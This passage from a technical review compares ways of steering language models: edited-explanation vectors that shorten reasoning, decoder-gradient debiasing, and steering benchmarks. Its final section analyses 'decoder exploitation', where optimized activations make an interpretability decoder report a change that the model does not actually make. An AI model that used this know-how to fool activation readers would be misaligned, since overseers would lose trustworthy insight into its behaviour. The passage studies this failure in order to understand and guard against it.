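The main experiments set α to 1 and start steering after the first 256 tokens. From then on, they apply the same vector at every paragraph break in the reasoning, whether or not the model was about to check anything. N is fixed in advance, so it can't adapt to the prompt as an edit to the current explanation can.

### A single edit at a single break

Before averaging, Vitenko tested whether a single edit does what its text describes. The test used two breaks from each of 200 correct solutions, one before an ordinary paragraph and one before "Wait". Vitenko also used a second fixed paragraph that predicts doubt, with the words "Wait, let me double-check that." Each edit was applied once, at α = 0.25, and the model then wrote 60 more tokens. The table shows how often the next paragraph began with doubt.

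| Added at the break | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edit that predicts doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit that predicts a continuation | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random vector of the same length | 6.5% | 94.1% |

Both edits had the intended effect and clearly beat the random vector. The effects were modest, since the model still doubted about three times out of four after the continuation edit. Vitenko kept α small on purpose, because at larger strengths even the control edits suppressed doubt.

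The doubt edit has the same weakness as the mouse edit. Its text contains "Wait", and the test counts paragraphs that begin with words like "Wait", so the vector may just have made that word more likely. Whole solutions are a better test, because a model that only avoided the word could still check its work.

### Whole solutions

On the full GSM8K test, VERS cut token use by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. Vitenko also tried a plain instruction: "Solve concisely. Avoid repeating calculations or explanations." It cut token use by 34.9% with almost no change in accuracy (−0.09 points). On the 322 GSM8K questions that were harder for the model, the instruction raised accuracy by 2.64 points, while VERS left it about the same.

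The comparison with the difference-of-means direction from the first section, built from 297 solutions, used the 997 easier GSM8K questions and MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems.

| Method | Tokens saved on easier GSM8K | Accuracy change (points) | Tokens saved on MATH-500 | Accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERS | 42.9% | −0.78 | 31.3% | −3.05 |
| Difference of means | 26.8% | −0.30 | 20.1% | −1.45 |
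| Instruction to be concise | 37.0% | −0.55 | 23.9% | −1.75 |
| Three random vectors | −18.9% to 0.0% | −0.2 to +0.1 | −7.6% to −5.2% | 0.00 to +0.35 |

VERS saved the most tokens and lost the most accuracy on both sets. This doesn't settle which method is better, because the methods were compared at different points on the trade-off between length and accuracy. Vitenko chose the strength of each direction separately, using the one that gave the shortest outputs while keeping the estimated accuracy loss on practice questions within 2 points. This gave α = 1 for VERS and α = 0.5 for the difference of means. The random vectors made solutions longer or left them the same, so the size of the push alone doesn't explain the savings.

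Another of Vitenko's experiments suggests that the two directions have different effects. On 150 mostly difficult questions, each direction at α = 1 removed about 90% of the paragraphs that began with doubt, but VERS shortened the typical reasoning by 55% and the difference of means by only 27%. Some of VERS's effect must therefore come from something other than removing doubt. The fixed paragraph is about calculating a total, so VERS may also push the model towards finishing. The accuracy figures from this experiment are too uncertain to compare.

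### SEAL, DEER and word bans

Vitenko also compared VERS with published methods for shortening reasoning, on 400 other problems from the MATH test. Like VERS, SEAL adds a direction, but it builds that direction by comparing activations from paragraphs that carry out a solution with activations from paragraphs that reflect on it or change approach. DEER, which doesn't steer, makes the model try a short answer at each "Wait" and ends the reasoning if the model is more than 95% confident in it. The simplest method bans words such as "Wait" and "But".

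| Method | Tokens saved | Accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DEER | 37.6% | −2.94 |
| VERS, α = 1 | 32.2% | −3.12 |
| Ban on doubt words everywhere | 30.5% | −5.06 |
| VERS, α = 0.5 | 29.8% | −1.62 |
| Ban at the start of paragraphs | 24.8% | −2.62 |
| SEAL's vector at VERS's breaks, α = 0.5 | 19.5% | −2.25 |
| SEAL, tuned strength | 18.6% | −1.75 |

The half-strength version of VERS, which Vitenko had planned before the comparison, looks much better than the full-strength one because it keeps nearly all of the savings and loses about half as much accuracy. It saved 10 points more than SEAL's vector did at the same breaks and strength, with no clear difference in accuracy. This is the best evidence so far that a direction from edited text can outperform one from recorded examples, at least for this task. The half-strength figures don't come from the MATH-500 problems, so they aren't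 directly comparable with those for the difference of means or the concise instruction.

The ban at the start of paragraphs applies at the same places as VERS but saves less, so VERS does more than suppress a few words. In one solution, the ban led the model to continue its checks in Chinese, which the counts of doubt miss because they only cover English words. With VERS at full strength, the model switched into Chinese in 37% of its solutions to competition problems.

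DEER saved more than VERS by stopping early, but stopping can lower accuracy. In another experiment, Vitenko let the model reason until it had given the same answer four times in a row. If the model then closed its reasoning and wrote its answer, accuracy was 3.9 points lower than if it continued normally. Continuing with VERS cut the remaining reasoning by 75% and changed accuracy by an estimated −0.3 points (95% interval −3.2 to +2.7).

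### Larger models and harder problems

Training an NLA takes a lot of compute, so Vitenko tested whether the direction from the 1.7B model works in larger Qwen3 models. He ran the same text through both models and fitted a linear map that predicts the larger model's activations from the smaller one's. Multiplying N by the map's matrix W and scaling the result to length 1 gives a direction for the larger model. Vitenko then chose the strength for each model on practice questions. The next table shows the results on the 400 MATH problems and on 128 competition problems.

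| Model | Tokens saved on MATH | Accuracy change (points) | Tokens saved on competitions | Accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.2% | −2.1 | 14.1% | −7.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.9% | −0.1 | 11.1% | −3.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.2% | −0.6 | 11.6% | −5.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 35.1% | −0.8 | 22.5% | −5.6 |

The savings on MATH carry over well. On the 8B and 30B models, difference-of-means directions built from the models' own activations saved less (26.7% and 25.9%). But the larger models solve 98–99% of these problems without steering, so their small accuracy losses are weak evidence of how well their reasoning holds up. The competition problems are a better test, and every model lost between 3 and 7 points on them. The other methods that Vitenko tried also lowered the estimated accuracy on these problems. On the 1.7B model, difference of means lowered it by 5.7 points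 and DEER by 2.2, though DEER's drop could be due to chance.

A model can also learn the shorter style through fine-tuning. Vitenko fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on its own steered solutions. Without steering, the fine-tuned model used 33.2% fewer tokens on 1,000 new MATH problems and scored 0.85 points lower. Fine-tuning on the shortest unsteered solutions reduced token use by only 0.2%.

The losses on hard problems likely occur because VERS also removes checks that the model needs. For example, before one of the 35 edits, the model had just calculated an area as 624, although the problem gave it as 288, and the next paragraph began with "But" and pointed out the contradiction. The edit replaced the prediction of that useful doubt with a plain continuation.

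Such useful checks are rare. Vitenko labelled 43,539 checks by making the model give its current answer before and after each one. Only 1.8% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The answer was right before and unchanged afterwards in 41.4% of cases, and wrong both times in 55.6%. Leaving out the useful checks when building the direction made no difference, since directions built from useful and from redundant checks were nearly identical (cosine 0.98 to 0.99).

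Vitenko then trained a probe to predict when a useful check was coming, and switched the steering off wherever it predicted one. The probe predicted useful checks fairly well, but using it preserved no more accuracy than switching the steering off at random points, and it saved fewer tokens (20.1% against 29.5%). Useful checks are so rare that most of the probe's positive predictions were false, and each false positive could allow a run of redundant checks.

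### Steering towards doubt

Vitenko built a second direction, P, to test whether an edit that predicts doubt would increase checking, the opposite of the effect of predicting continuation. P used the same 35 breaks and explanations, with the doubt paragraph in place of the continuation paragraph. It did not measurably increase the number of doubt paragraphs at any strength, but reversing the original direction, N, did. With −N at α = 0.25, the number of doubt paragraphs per solution rose from 28.7 to 53.2. At α = 1, more than half of the solutions ran into the token limit.

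The two texts have roughly opposite meanings, but P and N are almost at a right angle (their cosine is 0.022). Both are differences from the same original explanations, so they need not point in opposite directions. And because all 35 breaks come right before doubt, the original explanations often predicted doubt already. Editing them to predict doubt changes little, and scaling the small difference up to length 1 also scales up any accidental differences in it. The same doubt paragraph worked at ordinary breaks in the single-edit test. An engineer should therefore choose tokens where a concept is absent when adding it, and tokens where it is present when removing it.

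### What the verbalizer contributes

The NLA behind these results was less accurate on reasoning, the text that mattered here, than on web pages and chats, with an FVE of 0.304 compared with 0.632. Its explanations and their reconstructions therefore left out most of what distinguishes one reasoning activation from another. A steering direction can still work despite this, because subtracting one reconstruction from the other cancels the errors they share, and averaging over 35 breaks reduces the errors that vary.

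Vitenko suggests training the NLA on reasoning text, but a higher FVE may not be enough to make an NLA better for editing. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that the share of Qwen3-8B's explanations that named a plausible technique for a mathematics problem rose early in training and then fell, even as reconstruction kept improving. They also built a verbalizer that reads 28 layers and a summary of earlier tokens, and it revealed more on most of their tests. But its reconstructor still returns only the activation at layer 24, so editing a sentence about something the verbalizer found at another layer may hardly change the reconstruction. Bazzani and Mossing tested how well their NLAs read activations but did not test how well edits to the explanations steer.

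A more basic gap in the evidence, which Vitenko acknowledges, is that nobody knows whether VERS needs the verbalizer's explanations. An engineer could instead write one text that predicts a check and another that predicts a continuation, run both through the reconstructor, and subtract one output from the other. Vitenko did not try this, so the results show that the reconstructor can turn text into a useful direction, but not that reading the model's activations helped.

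Some of Vitenko's measurements suggest that the explanations matter less than the fixed paragraph. Replacing the solution that supplied all the activations, or using many solutions at once, produced nearly identical directions (cosines between 0.93 and 0.999), but rewording the fixed paragraph in five ways produced directions with an average cosine of only 0.754. For Qwen3-8B, a direction built from explanations of its own activations was almost the same as the one converted from the 1.7B model (a cosine of 0.958) and saved exactly as many tokens on practice questions.

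The missing experiment would take little compute, because it needs only the reconstructor and a few handwritten sentences. If these worked as well as edited explanations, VERS would in effect be a text-to-vector map, like the text-only version of HyperSteer. The verbalizer would still have been needed to train the reconstructor, and engineers could still use its explanations as a guide to phrasing their own texts. But successful steering would then not be evidence that the explanations describe what the model is doing.

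## How decoder-based control compares with direct steering and fine-tuning

There are few published comparisons between decoder-based control and its alternatives, and most cover a single task. VERS shortened mathematical reasoning more than a difference-of-means direction or a plain instruction did, but it also reduced accuracy more than either. SelfIE beat ROME at editing facts, but hardware limits prevented ROME from editing the middle layers. The main evidence on control through a decoder's gradient is a test in which Pan and colleagues tried to make two models less biased.

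### The CrowS-Pairs test

CrowS-Pairs is a set of sentence pairs. One sentence in each pair expresses a stereotype, and the other is a slightly edited version without it. In one pair, the first sentence calls people who live in trailer parks alcoholics, and the second says the same of people who live in mansions. The model doesn't write a reply. One runs both sentences through it and computes

d = log p(stereotyped sentence) − log p(edited sentence)

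Pan and colleagues report two measures. The *gap* is the average absolute value of d. The *stereotype share* is the percentage of pairs in which d is positive, meaning that the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability. Without control, Llama-3-8B-Instruct has a gap of 4.05, so one sentence in a pair is typically about 57 times as probable as the other.

The ideal stereotype share is 50%, but the ideal gap is less obvious. Pan and colleagues treat a smaller gap as better, though even a model without prejudice would have some gap between "trailer parks" and "mansions" because the expressions aren't equally common.

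### What each method learned from

All the methods except prompting changed the model's weights, but they learned from different data.

| Method | Training text | How the wanted behaviour enters |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | None | "Pretend you are unbiased." before each sentence |
| RepE | Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions | Prompts to pretend to be an unbiased or a biased person |
| SFT | StereoSet, 2,000 sequences labelled biased or unbiased | The unbiased sequences, as text to imitate |
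| DPO | StereoSet | The unbiased sequence preferred to the biased one |
| LatentQA | Dolly, another set of ordinary instructions | 15 question-answer pairs about an unbiased assistant |

RepE (representation engineering) has two versions. One adds a steering vector while the model generates text, and the other trains the weights to approximate the effect of such a vector. Pan and colleagues used the second, which makes the comparison with LatentQA fairer but means the test includes no direct steering.

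Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of the unbiased text. The biased and unbiased versions of a sentence probably share most of their words, so SFT would mostly train the model on words unrelated to the stereotype.

DPO (direct preference optimization) targets the difference itself. If d₀ is the value of d before training, its loss on a pair amounts to

L = −log σ(β(d₀ − d))

where σ is the function that turns a score into a probability and β is a constant. The loss falls whenever d falls. DPO therefore trained on almost exactly the quantity that CrowS-Pairs measures, using data that Pan and colleagues describe as very similar to the test.

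LatentQA used no examples of biased or unbiased text. Pan and colleagues instructed the target model to imagine that it had no stereotypes. The decoder read the resulting activations and answered 15 fixed questions, such as what the assistant's overall demeanour is. Its answers, which mention openness, neutrality and inclusivity, became the control target. This keeps the control target's wording close to what the decoder learned in training. Pan and colleagues then trained the target model's lower layers on the Dolly instructions. The decoder had learned to read only layer 15, but they had it read each layer up to 15 in turn because this worked better.

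### Results on two models

| Method | Llama-3-8B: gap | Llama-3-8B: stereotype share | Gemma-3-4B: gap | Gemma-3-4B: stereotype share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 4.05 ± 0.09 | 64.3 ± 1.2% | 5.59 ± 0.13 | 57.3 ± 1.2% |
| Prompting | 3.95 ± 0.09 | 67.9 ± 1.1% | 8.44 ± 0.21 | 50.8 ± 1.1% |
| RepE | 4.38 ± 0.10 | 61.5 ± 1.2% | 7.88 ± 0.18 | 56.9 ± 1.2% |
| SFT | 4.61 ± 0.11 | 64.5 ± 1.2% | 5.28 ± 0.12 | 58.3 ± 1.2% |
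| DPO | 3.82 ± 0.09 | 61.7 ± 1.2% | 5.57 ± 0.12 | 51.2 ± 1.2% |
| LatentQA | 3.70 ± 0.09 | 60.9 ± 1.2% | 5.07 ± 0.13 | 47.6 ± 1.2% |

Pan and colleagues conclude from the Llama results that only LatentQA reduces bias significantly on both measures. The ± values look like standard errors, since a share of 64.3% has a standard error of 1.2 points on about 1,600 pairs, which is roughly the size of CrowS-Pairs. The following calculation is the author's, not theirs. It treats the results of any two methods as independent samples and divides the difference between them by its standard error:

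z = (x₁ − x₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)

A z-score of about 2 or more would rarely arise by chance. On Llama, comparing LatentQA with no control gives z-scores of 2.75 for the gap and 2.0 for the share, while comparing DPO with no control gives 1.8 and 1.5. So the claim holds, though only barely for the share.

The Llama results don't show whether LatentQA or DPO is better, because comparing them directly gives only 0.9 for the gap and 0.5 for the share. A tie with DPO is still a good result for a method that used no labelled examples of bias.

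The samples aren't independent, because every method was tested on the same sentence pairs. A pair with a large gap under one method probably has a large gap under the others too, and a paired analysis would remove that shared variation. In such an analysis, the difference between LatentQA and DPO would be significant if their gaps had a correlation above about 0.77. However, the standard errors account only for the choice of sentences, and a second training run of either method might easily change its gap by 0.12.

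On Gemma, LatentQA's gap is clearly smaller than DPO's (z = 2.8) but not clearly smaller than SFT's (z = 1.2). Its stereotype share of 47.6% is the lowest in the table, but because this is below 50%, the model now slightly favours the edited sentences. Prompting and DPO are closer to 50%, at 0.8 and 1.2 points away compared with LatentQA's 2.4, though differences this small could be chance. All three are much closer to 50% than the uncontrolled model.

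The prompting result on Gemma shows why the share isn't enough on its own. The model favours the stereotyped sentence almost exactly half the time, but its gap grows from 5.59 to 8.44, so its preferences in both directions get stronger.

The gap can also mislead. If training made all of Llama's preferences about 9% weaker, including those unrelated to bias, the gap would fall from 4.05 to 3.70 but the share wouldn't change. LatentQA also lowered the share, so general weakening can't be the whole explanation, but a test of ordinary language ability before and after training would show how much of the effect was specific to bias.

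### Whether a nonlinear reader explains the difference

RepE made the gap larger on both models. Pan and colleagues say RepE pushed some pairs past equality, and they suspect that bias may not correspond to a single direction in the activations. RepE can only push along a direction, whereas a decoder's gradient can in principle follow a curved path.

The first part of this explanation doesn't fit the numbers well. Suppose that four pairs have d values of 5, 4, 3 and −4. The gap is 4 and the stereotype share 75%. If RepE lowers every d by the same amount, the following happens:

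| Shift | New values of d | Gap | Stereotype share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 3, 2, −5 | 3.5 | 75% |
| 3.5 | 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −7.5 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 4.5 | 0.5, −0.5, −1.5, −8.5 | 2.75 | 25% |

An even push towards the edited sentences shrinks the gap until the model prefers the stereotyped sentence in 50% of pairs, and widens it only after that. This holds for any set of pairs because the average distance to a point is smallest when the point is the median. With RepE, Llama still preferred the stereotyped sentence in 61.5% of pairs and Gemma in 56.9%, so an even push would have made both gaps smaller.

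RepE must therefore have affected some pairs much more than others. On Gemma, the gap grew by 41% while the share hardly changed, which is consistent with all the preferences, in both directions, becoming more extreme. Steering so strongly that activations move off-distribution could plausibly cause this, whether or not bias is linear.

Strength is therefore one alternative explanation for RepE's poor result, and Pan and colleagues report only one RepE setting per model. Another is that the two methods used different instructions. LatentQA started from a request to answer with as few stereotypes as possible, while RepE used the contrast between pretending to be biased and pretending to be unbiased, which may bring in whatever else the model associates with a bigoted character. The methods also used different stimuli and may have trained for different lengths of time. Both trained weights,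 so weight training itself can't explain the difference here, but it could explain part of the difference in the Golden Gate demonstration, where the version of RepE used for comparison only added a vector.

A second test on Llama gives little support to the nonlinear explanation. Pan and colleagues tried to make the model complete the openings of negative texts positively, then did the reverse. A classifier judged 37.3% of RepE's completions positive, compared with 24.5% for prompting and 23.0% for LatentQA. In the other direction, LatentQA led with 50.4% negative completions, compared with 47.0% for RepE and 41.6% for prompting. LatentQA's text was also more varied in both directions. If the shape of the concept determined which method works best, we would expect the same method to win in both directions. A difference in steering strength seems at least as likely an explanation.

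One could test the explanation by recording how LatentQA's training changed the activations at layer 15, averaging that change into a single vector, and adding the vector to the original model. If this reduced bias as much as LatentQA did, the model's representation of bias would be linear enough to steer with one vector, and RepE would have found a poor direction. The test is worth running before accepting the explanation because a model's representation of the Othello board looked nonlinear until someone labelled the discs differently.

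### General steering benchmarks

In *AxBench*, a larger benchmark of steering methods, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested 12 methods on the same 500 concepts with Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each concept had 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without it. They scored replies on how well they expressed the concept, and on relevance and fluency, as Sun and colleagues later did for HyperSteer. They tried 14 strengths for each steering method and used the best one for each concept.

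Prompting scored highest, averaging 0.894 out of 2. The fine-tuning methods followed, from 0.741 for LoReFT, which trains a small change to the activations, to 0.615 for LoRA. The best steering vector, ReFT-r1, scored 0.543 using a direction learned by gradient descent. Difference of means scored 0.239. Directions from sparse autoencoders, which break activations into a large dictionary of features without using labels, scored 0.165. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the low ranking of sparse autoencoders and argues that they can outperform simple baselines.

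Wu and colleagues also measured how well each method detects a concept. A linear probe ranked a text with the concept above one without it 94% of the time. As a steering vector, the same probe scored 0.098, less than half the score of difference of means, which was no better at detection. SelfIE, LatentQA and Activation Oracles can all read some concepts, but we can infer little from this about how well a model will respond to steering based on their readings.

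Yang and colleagues extended this kind of comparison in 2026 with SteerScope, which covers 23 methods and 11 kinds of side effect. The side effects include losses in knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, and changes in refusal and social bias. The table shows some of their results for English prompts alongside the AxBench scores for the same model (Gemma-2-2B) and layer. The two benchmarks used different training data.

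| Method | AxBench score | SteerScope: gain in concept | SteerScope: loss of relevance | SteerScope: loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoReFT | 0.722 | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| SFT (fewer concepts) | 0.714 | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
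| Supervised steering vector | 0.001 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| A-PSR | – | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

Fine-tuning put more of the concept into the replies than prompting, but made them less relevant to the question. Across all the side effects, no method that edits activations produced a stronger effect than prompting without doing more damage. Methods that learn their edit by gradient descent generally had a better trade-off between effect and damage than those that compute it from averages.

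Such rankings can depend heavily on details. The supervised steering vector, a single vector trained to make example replies more probable, came last in AxBench and barely worked. In SteerScope, it expressed the concept more than twice as strongly as difference of means, but did more damage. A single comparison between LatentQA and RepE could also depend on details.

Decoder gradients are missing from both benchmarks and from Yang and colleagues' longer catalogue of steering methods. HyperSteer has a similar purpose, since it turns a sentence into a vector, but ODESteer works more like decoder gradients. It trains a small nonlinear classifier to tell activations with the concept from those without it, then moves the activation along the classifier's gradient in several steps, much as the dinner example does with a decoder. Its overall gain on Gemma-2-2B was below 0.1, so Yang and colleagues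 left it out of their table of results across languages. Following a nonlinear classifier's gradient was therefore not enough to make ODESteer work well on these concepts. A decoder trained on thousands of instructions might do better, but none has been tested on the benchmark.

### Imitating a prompt without a decoder

The top method in the concept column, A-PSR, suggests a more direct rival to LatentQA. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, start from the fact that an instruction works by changing activations, and that one can measure the change. They let a model answer with an instruction in its prompt, run the same answer through it without the instruction, and subtract the activations. The difference is large at some tokens and almost zero at others. A constant steering vector can't reproduce this pattern, so they let the strength depend on the activation:

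h′ = h + α · max(0, w · h + b) · z

Here z is the steering direction, and w and b are trained values that determine how strongly to apply it. For the dinner request, the edit could be strong just before the assistant names a dish and stay off for the rest of the reply. A-PSR makes this kind of edit at every layer. One way to train it is to match the activations that the instruction produced, using only answers that followed the instruction well.

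LatentQA also starts from an instruction, but it uses a decoder to turn the instruction's activations into answers, then uses the gradient of those answers to change the model. This extra step may help, because the answers keep the general disposition and drop the details of one prompt. It may also lose information that A-PSR would have kept. Comparing the two methods on the same instructions would show whether the decoder adds anything, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

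Both methods, like prompting, depend on an instruction that the model can follow, and on some tasks an instruction doesn't help much. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models can judge the logic of an argument without being swayed by how believable its content is. On English problems, steering brought Gemma-2-9B to 98.3% on a score that penalizes such bias. Fine-tuning reached 98.8%, while prompting the model to reason step by step reached only 69.9%. Prompting therefore ranks first in the general benchmarks partly because they mostly test concepts that one can ask a model to mention.

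CrowS-Pairs may be another such case. Instructing Llama to pretend to be unbiased raised its stereotype share, but the test scores bare sentences, not replies, so the instruction was unlikely to work as it normally would.

### How the source of a vector changes its success

A decoder can also look better than it is when it is compared with a weak steering vector. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) kept the steering procedure the same and changed only the activations used to build the vector. It tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on tasks such as mentioning coffee, writing in an angry style and refusing requests. It reported average success rates, counting a reply as a success only if it showed the behaviour and was still readable.

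| Text that supplies the activations | Last token only | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question, no answer | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The best source for a steering vector is the model's state just before it starts to answer, when the text contains no example of the behaviour. The worst is an average of the model's states over text that visibly shows the behaviour. Ye and colleagues conclude that a good steering vector captures what the model is about to do rather than what it has already written.

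They improved on this with *tail subtraction*. For the dinner request, the full prompt would contain an instruction to recommend vegan food, a few examples, the user's question, and the start of an answer that breaks off just before the dish. The tail is the same question and unfinished answer on their own. The vector is the average difference at the last token:

v = average of (h_full − h_tail)

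The effects of the question and the unfinished sentence cancel, leaving the effect of the instruction and examples. With vectors built from averages, this raised success from 0.601 with ordinary negative examples to 0.863 on Gemma-2-9B, and from 0.348 to 0.546 on Llama-3.1-8B. These are the best results across many layers and strengths, so a vector with its layer and strength fixed in advance would do somewhat worse.

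AxBench built its difference-of-means vectors by averaging activations over all the tokens of examples whose instructions didn't mention the concept, which is close to the weakest source in the table. The vectors' low scores therefore partly reflect how they were built. The same may be true of RepE in the CrowS-Pairs test, since Ye and colleagues describe its usual source as prompts with their answers. LatentQA's decoder was trained partly on activations from the user's request, before any reply, so some of its advantage over RepE could come from using activations from a better position. The fair baseline for a decoder is a vector with tail subtraction.

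### Choosing a method

| Method | Data for a new behaviour | Compute | How long the change lasts | Range of concepts | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | An instruction | Almost none | While the instruction is in the prompt | Whatever the model can do when told | Strong |
| Difference-of-means direction | Tens to hundreds of contrasting examples | A few hundred forward passes | While one adds the vector | Concepts close to a single direction | Strong, but results vary with the recipe |
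| Fine-tuning (SFT, LoRA, DPO) | Tens to thousands of replies or preferences | A training run | Until one removes the adapter or restores the weights | Anything the examples can show | Strong |
| Decoder gradient, activations only | A question and an answer | Many passes through the decoder for each prompt | One reply, or while one adds the resulting vector | What the decoder can read | Almost none |
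| Decoder gradient, weights (LatentQA) | Question-answer pairs and ordinary prompts | A training run, plus the decoder's own | Until one removes the adapter | General dispositions that the decoder can read | One team, two models |
| SelfIE edits | One prompt and its descriptions | A search, then seconds to minutes | Until one restores the layer | Concepts the model can describe in its own activations | One team, one model |
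| Edited explanations (NLA) | One or more edited explanations | Expensive to train the NLA, then little | While one adds the vector | What the reconstructor can express | Two demonstrations and one detailed study |

Prompting is the sensible first choice for the dinner request and for most behaviours a prompt can describe. If the instruction takes up too much of the prompt, or users can talk the model out of it, a steering vector is the next thing to try. Its strength can also be adjusted, unlike that of an instruction. Fine-tuning suits a lasting change when there are good replies to train on, or when the model has to run in ordinary software.

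With a decoder, the engineer does not have to collect examples, but this advantage has shrunk now that a language model can write them. Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 per example, or under a cent for all 144 examples of a concept. But the kind of data still matters. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), the steering vectors come from labelled prompts, while fine-tuning needs complete replies to imitate. LatentQA needs neither, but Pan and colleagues used four A100 processors to train its decoder. Decoder-based control therefore makes sense for someone who already has a decoder for inspection or wants to try hundreds of behaviours on one model.

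Explanation edits make the most sense for changing one specific thing at one token, such as a planned rhyme, when a trained NLA for the model already exists. SelfIE needs no trained decoder, so it is an option for a quick edit to a large model on limited hardware, provided one checks the edit on reworded prompts.

LatentQA would be most valuable for a behaviour that is easy to describe but hard to illustrate with examples, and that an instruction can't produce. But its decoder was trained on activations produced by instructions, so it may not read such a behaviour well. The debiasing result on Llama is the best sign that LatentQA can sometimes succeed where an instruction fails. The instruction in that test was "Pretend you are unbiased". Repeating the test with the longer instruction that supplied LatentQA's control target would show whether the decoder or the wording made the difference.

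## How optimization can change the decoder's answer but not the model

The CrowS-Pairs results show that optimizing a decoder's answer can also change the target model. *Decoder exploitation*, where only the answer changes, is still possible because the decoder and the target can respond to different parts of the same activation.

### One activation, two gradients

In the dinner example, let δ be a small change to the activation. The decoder's logit for "a vegan dish" changes by g · δ, where g is the gradient of that logit with respect to the activation. The target model's own logit for recommending a vegan dish changes by w · δ, where w is the corresponding gradient. The optimizer can compute g, but it never computes w, because that would require running the target's upper layers and scoring the reply.

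Many different changes would raise the decoder's logit by a given amount Δs. The shortest one points along g:

δ = Δs · g / ‖g‖²

It changes the behaviour's logit by

w · δ = Δs (g · w) / ‖g‖²

So the result depends on g · w, the dot product of the two gradients. If the gradients are at a right angle, the model's choice of dinner stays the same however confident the decoder becomes. If the dot product is negative, steak becomes more likely.

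Suppose g = (1, 3) and w = (2, 0), and both logits start at −2 (a probability of 12%). The optimizer is set to raise the decoder's logit by 4.

| Change to the activation | Length | Decoder's probability of "a vegan dish" | Probability that the target recommends one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 12% | 12% |
| Along g: (0.4, 1.2) | 1.26 | 88% | 23% |
| Along w: (1.26, 0) | 1.26 | 32% | 63% |
| At a right angle to w: (0, 1.33) | 1.33 | 88% | 12% |

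An engineer who looked only at the decoder would keep the change along g and discard the one along w, even though the change along w affects the dinner far more. The change in the last row purely exploits the decoder, meeting the decoder target just as well without changing the model's behaviour at all. It is only 5% longer than the shortest change, so a penalty on length would do little to prevent it.

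For changes of equal length, the effect of following g on the behaviour, as a fraction of the best possible effect, is the cosine of the angle between g and w, which is 0.32 here. An activation in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 numbers, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 1/64 in size. A trained decoder should do much better than that, but none of the work on LatentQA or Activation Oracles discussed so far appears to report this cosine or to measure exploitation directly in another way. The evidence is indirect, and much of it comes from other kinds of reader.

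### Directions that training never tested

It may seem odd that a trained decoder would put a weight of 3 on a number the target ignores. But training can only correct what shows up in the training data. Suppose that on ordinary text, the second number always stays between −0.01 and 0.01. A decoder with g = (1, 3) and one with g = (1, 0) then give logits that differ by at most 0.03, and hardly any training example would favour one over the other. (For a linear reader this is exact in the limit: each gradient step adds a combination of training activations to g, so any part of g at a right angle to all of them keeps its starting value.)

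An optimizer then moves the second number by 1.2, which is 120 times further than it ever moved in training. The logit rises by 4 points, and 3.6 of them come from the untested weight. This is why off-distribution activations are so useful for exploiting the decoder. The target model's upper layers have never received such activations either, so the model may produce gibberish rather than text about steak.

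Barez and colleagues list the decoder's ability to generalize among LatentQA's technical challenges. According to Karvonen and colleagues, earlier decoders of this kind had mostly been tested on new examples of what they were trained on, such as unfamiliar user attributes, and nobody had studied how they did on very different tasks. Activation Oracles were their attempt to fix that with broader training. But an activation changed by a hundred gradient steps is new to the decoder in a different way than a new task on an ordinary activation.

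The decoder and the target can disagree even on an ordinary activation, because it can contain information that the decoder reads but the target never uses. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained small language models with extra linear readouts so that chosen content stayed readable at one layer. Newly trained probes could read that content very well, but Dingeto warns that it can have almost no influence on behaviour, and reports that replacing the activation at that layer moved behaviour by only about 0.003. In the notation above, g was large and g · w was close to zero.

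### When the decoder supplies the answer

Part of a decoder's answer may not come from the activation at all. Write its logit as

s = b + g · h

where b is what the decoder would assume about any assistant. Suppose b is so favourable to "a vegan dish" that the decoder starts at 88%. An optimization that stops at 85% ends before its first step, and the assistant recommends steak as before. If b is very unfavourable, the optimizer has to push the activation much further to overcome an assumption that has nothing to do with this target.

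Li and colleagues tested decoders on invented people with made-up countries, foods and sports, and found that the decoders often answered from their own knowledge. In one experiment, the decoder had learned these people's biographies but the target had not. They argue that a faithful decoder should then score zero, because the target's activations can't contain the facts. A LatentQA decoder was right for 12% of questions about countries and 45% of questions about favourite foods. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so 12% could be little more than guessing, but 45% is hard to explain that way. When only the target had learned the biographies, the decoder got none of the questions right.

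In another version, the target had learned biographies of people with realistic names but shuffled attributes. The decoder's answers matched the original, unshuffled attributes better than the ones the target had learned. Apparently the decoder read the name from the activations and guessed the attributes.

This suggests a specific way for control to go wrong. Suppose an engineer wants the target to believe that Alice comes from Peru, and optimizes the activation until the decoder answers "Peru". If the decoder infers countries from names, the gradient may point towards an activation that encodes a more Peruvian-sounding name, which would leave the target's belief about Alice unchanged.

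Activations contain enough of the prompt for such inferences. Li and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations at layer 15. An ordinary Llama model that received only the reconstructed text named a country's currency correctly 82% of the time, compared with 78% for a LatentQA decoder that received the activations.

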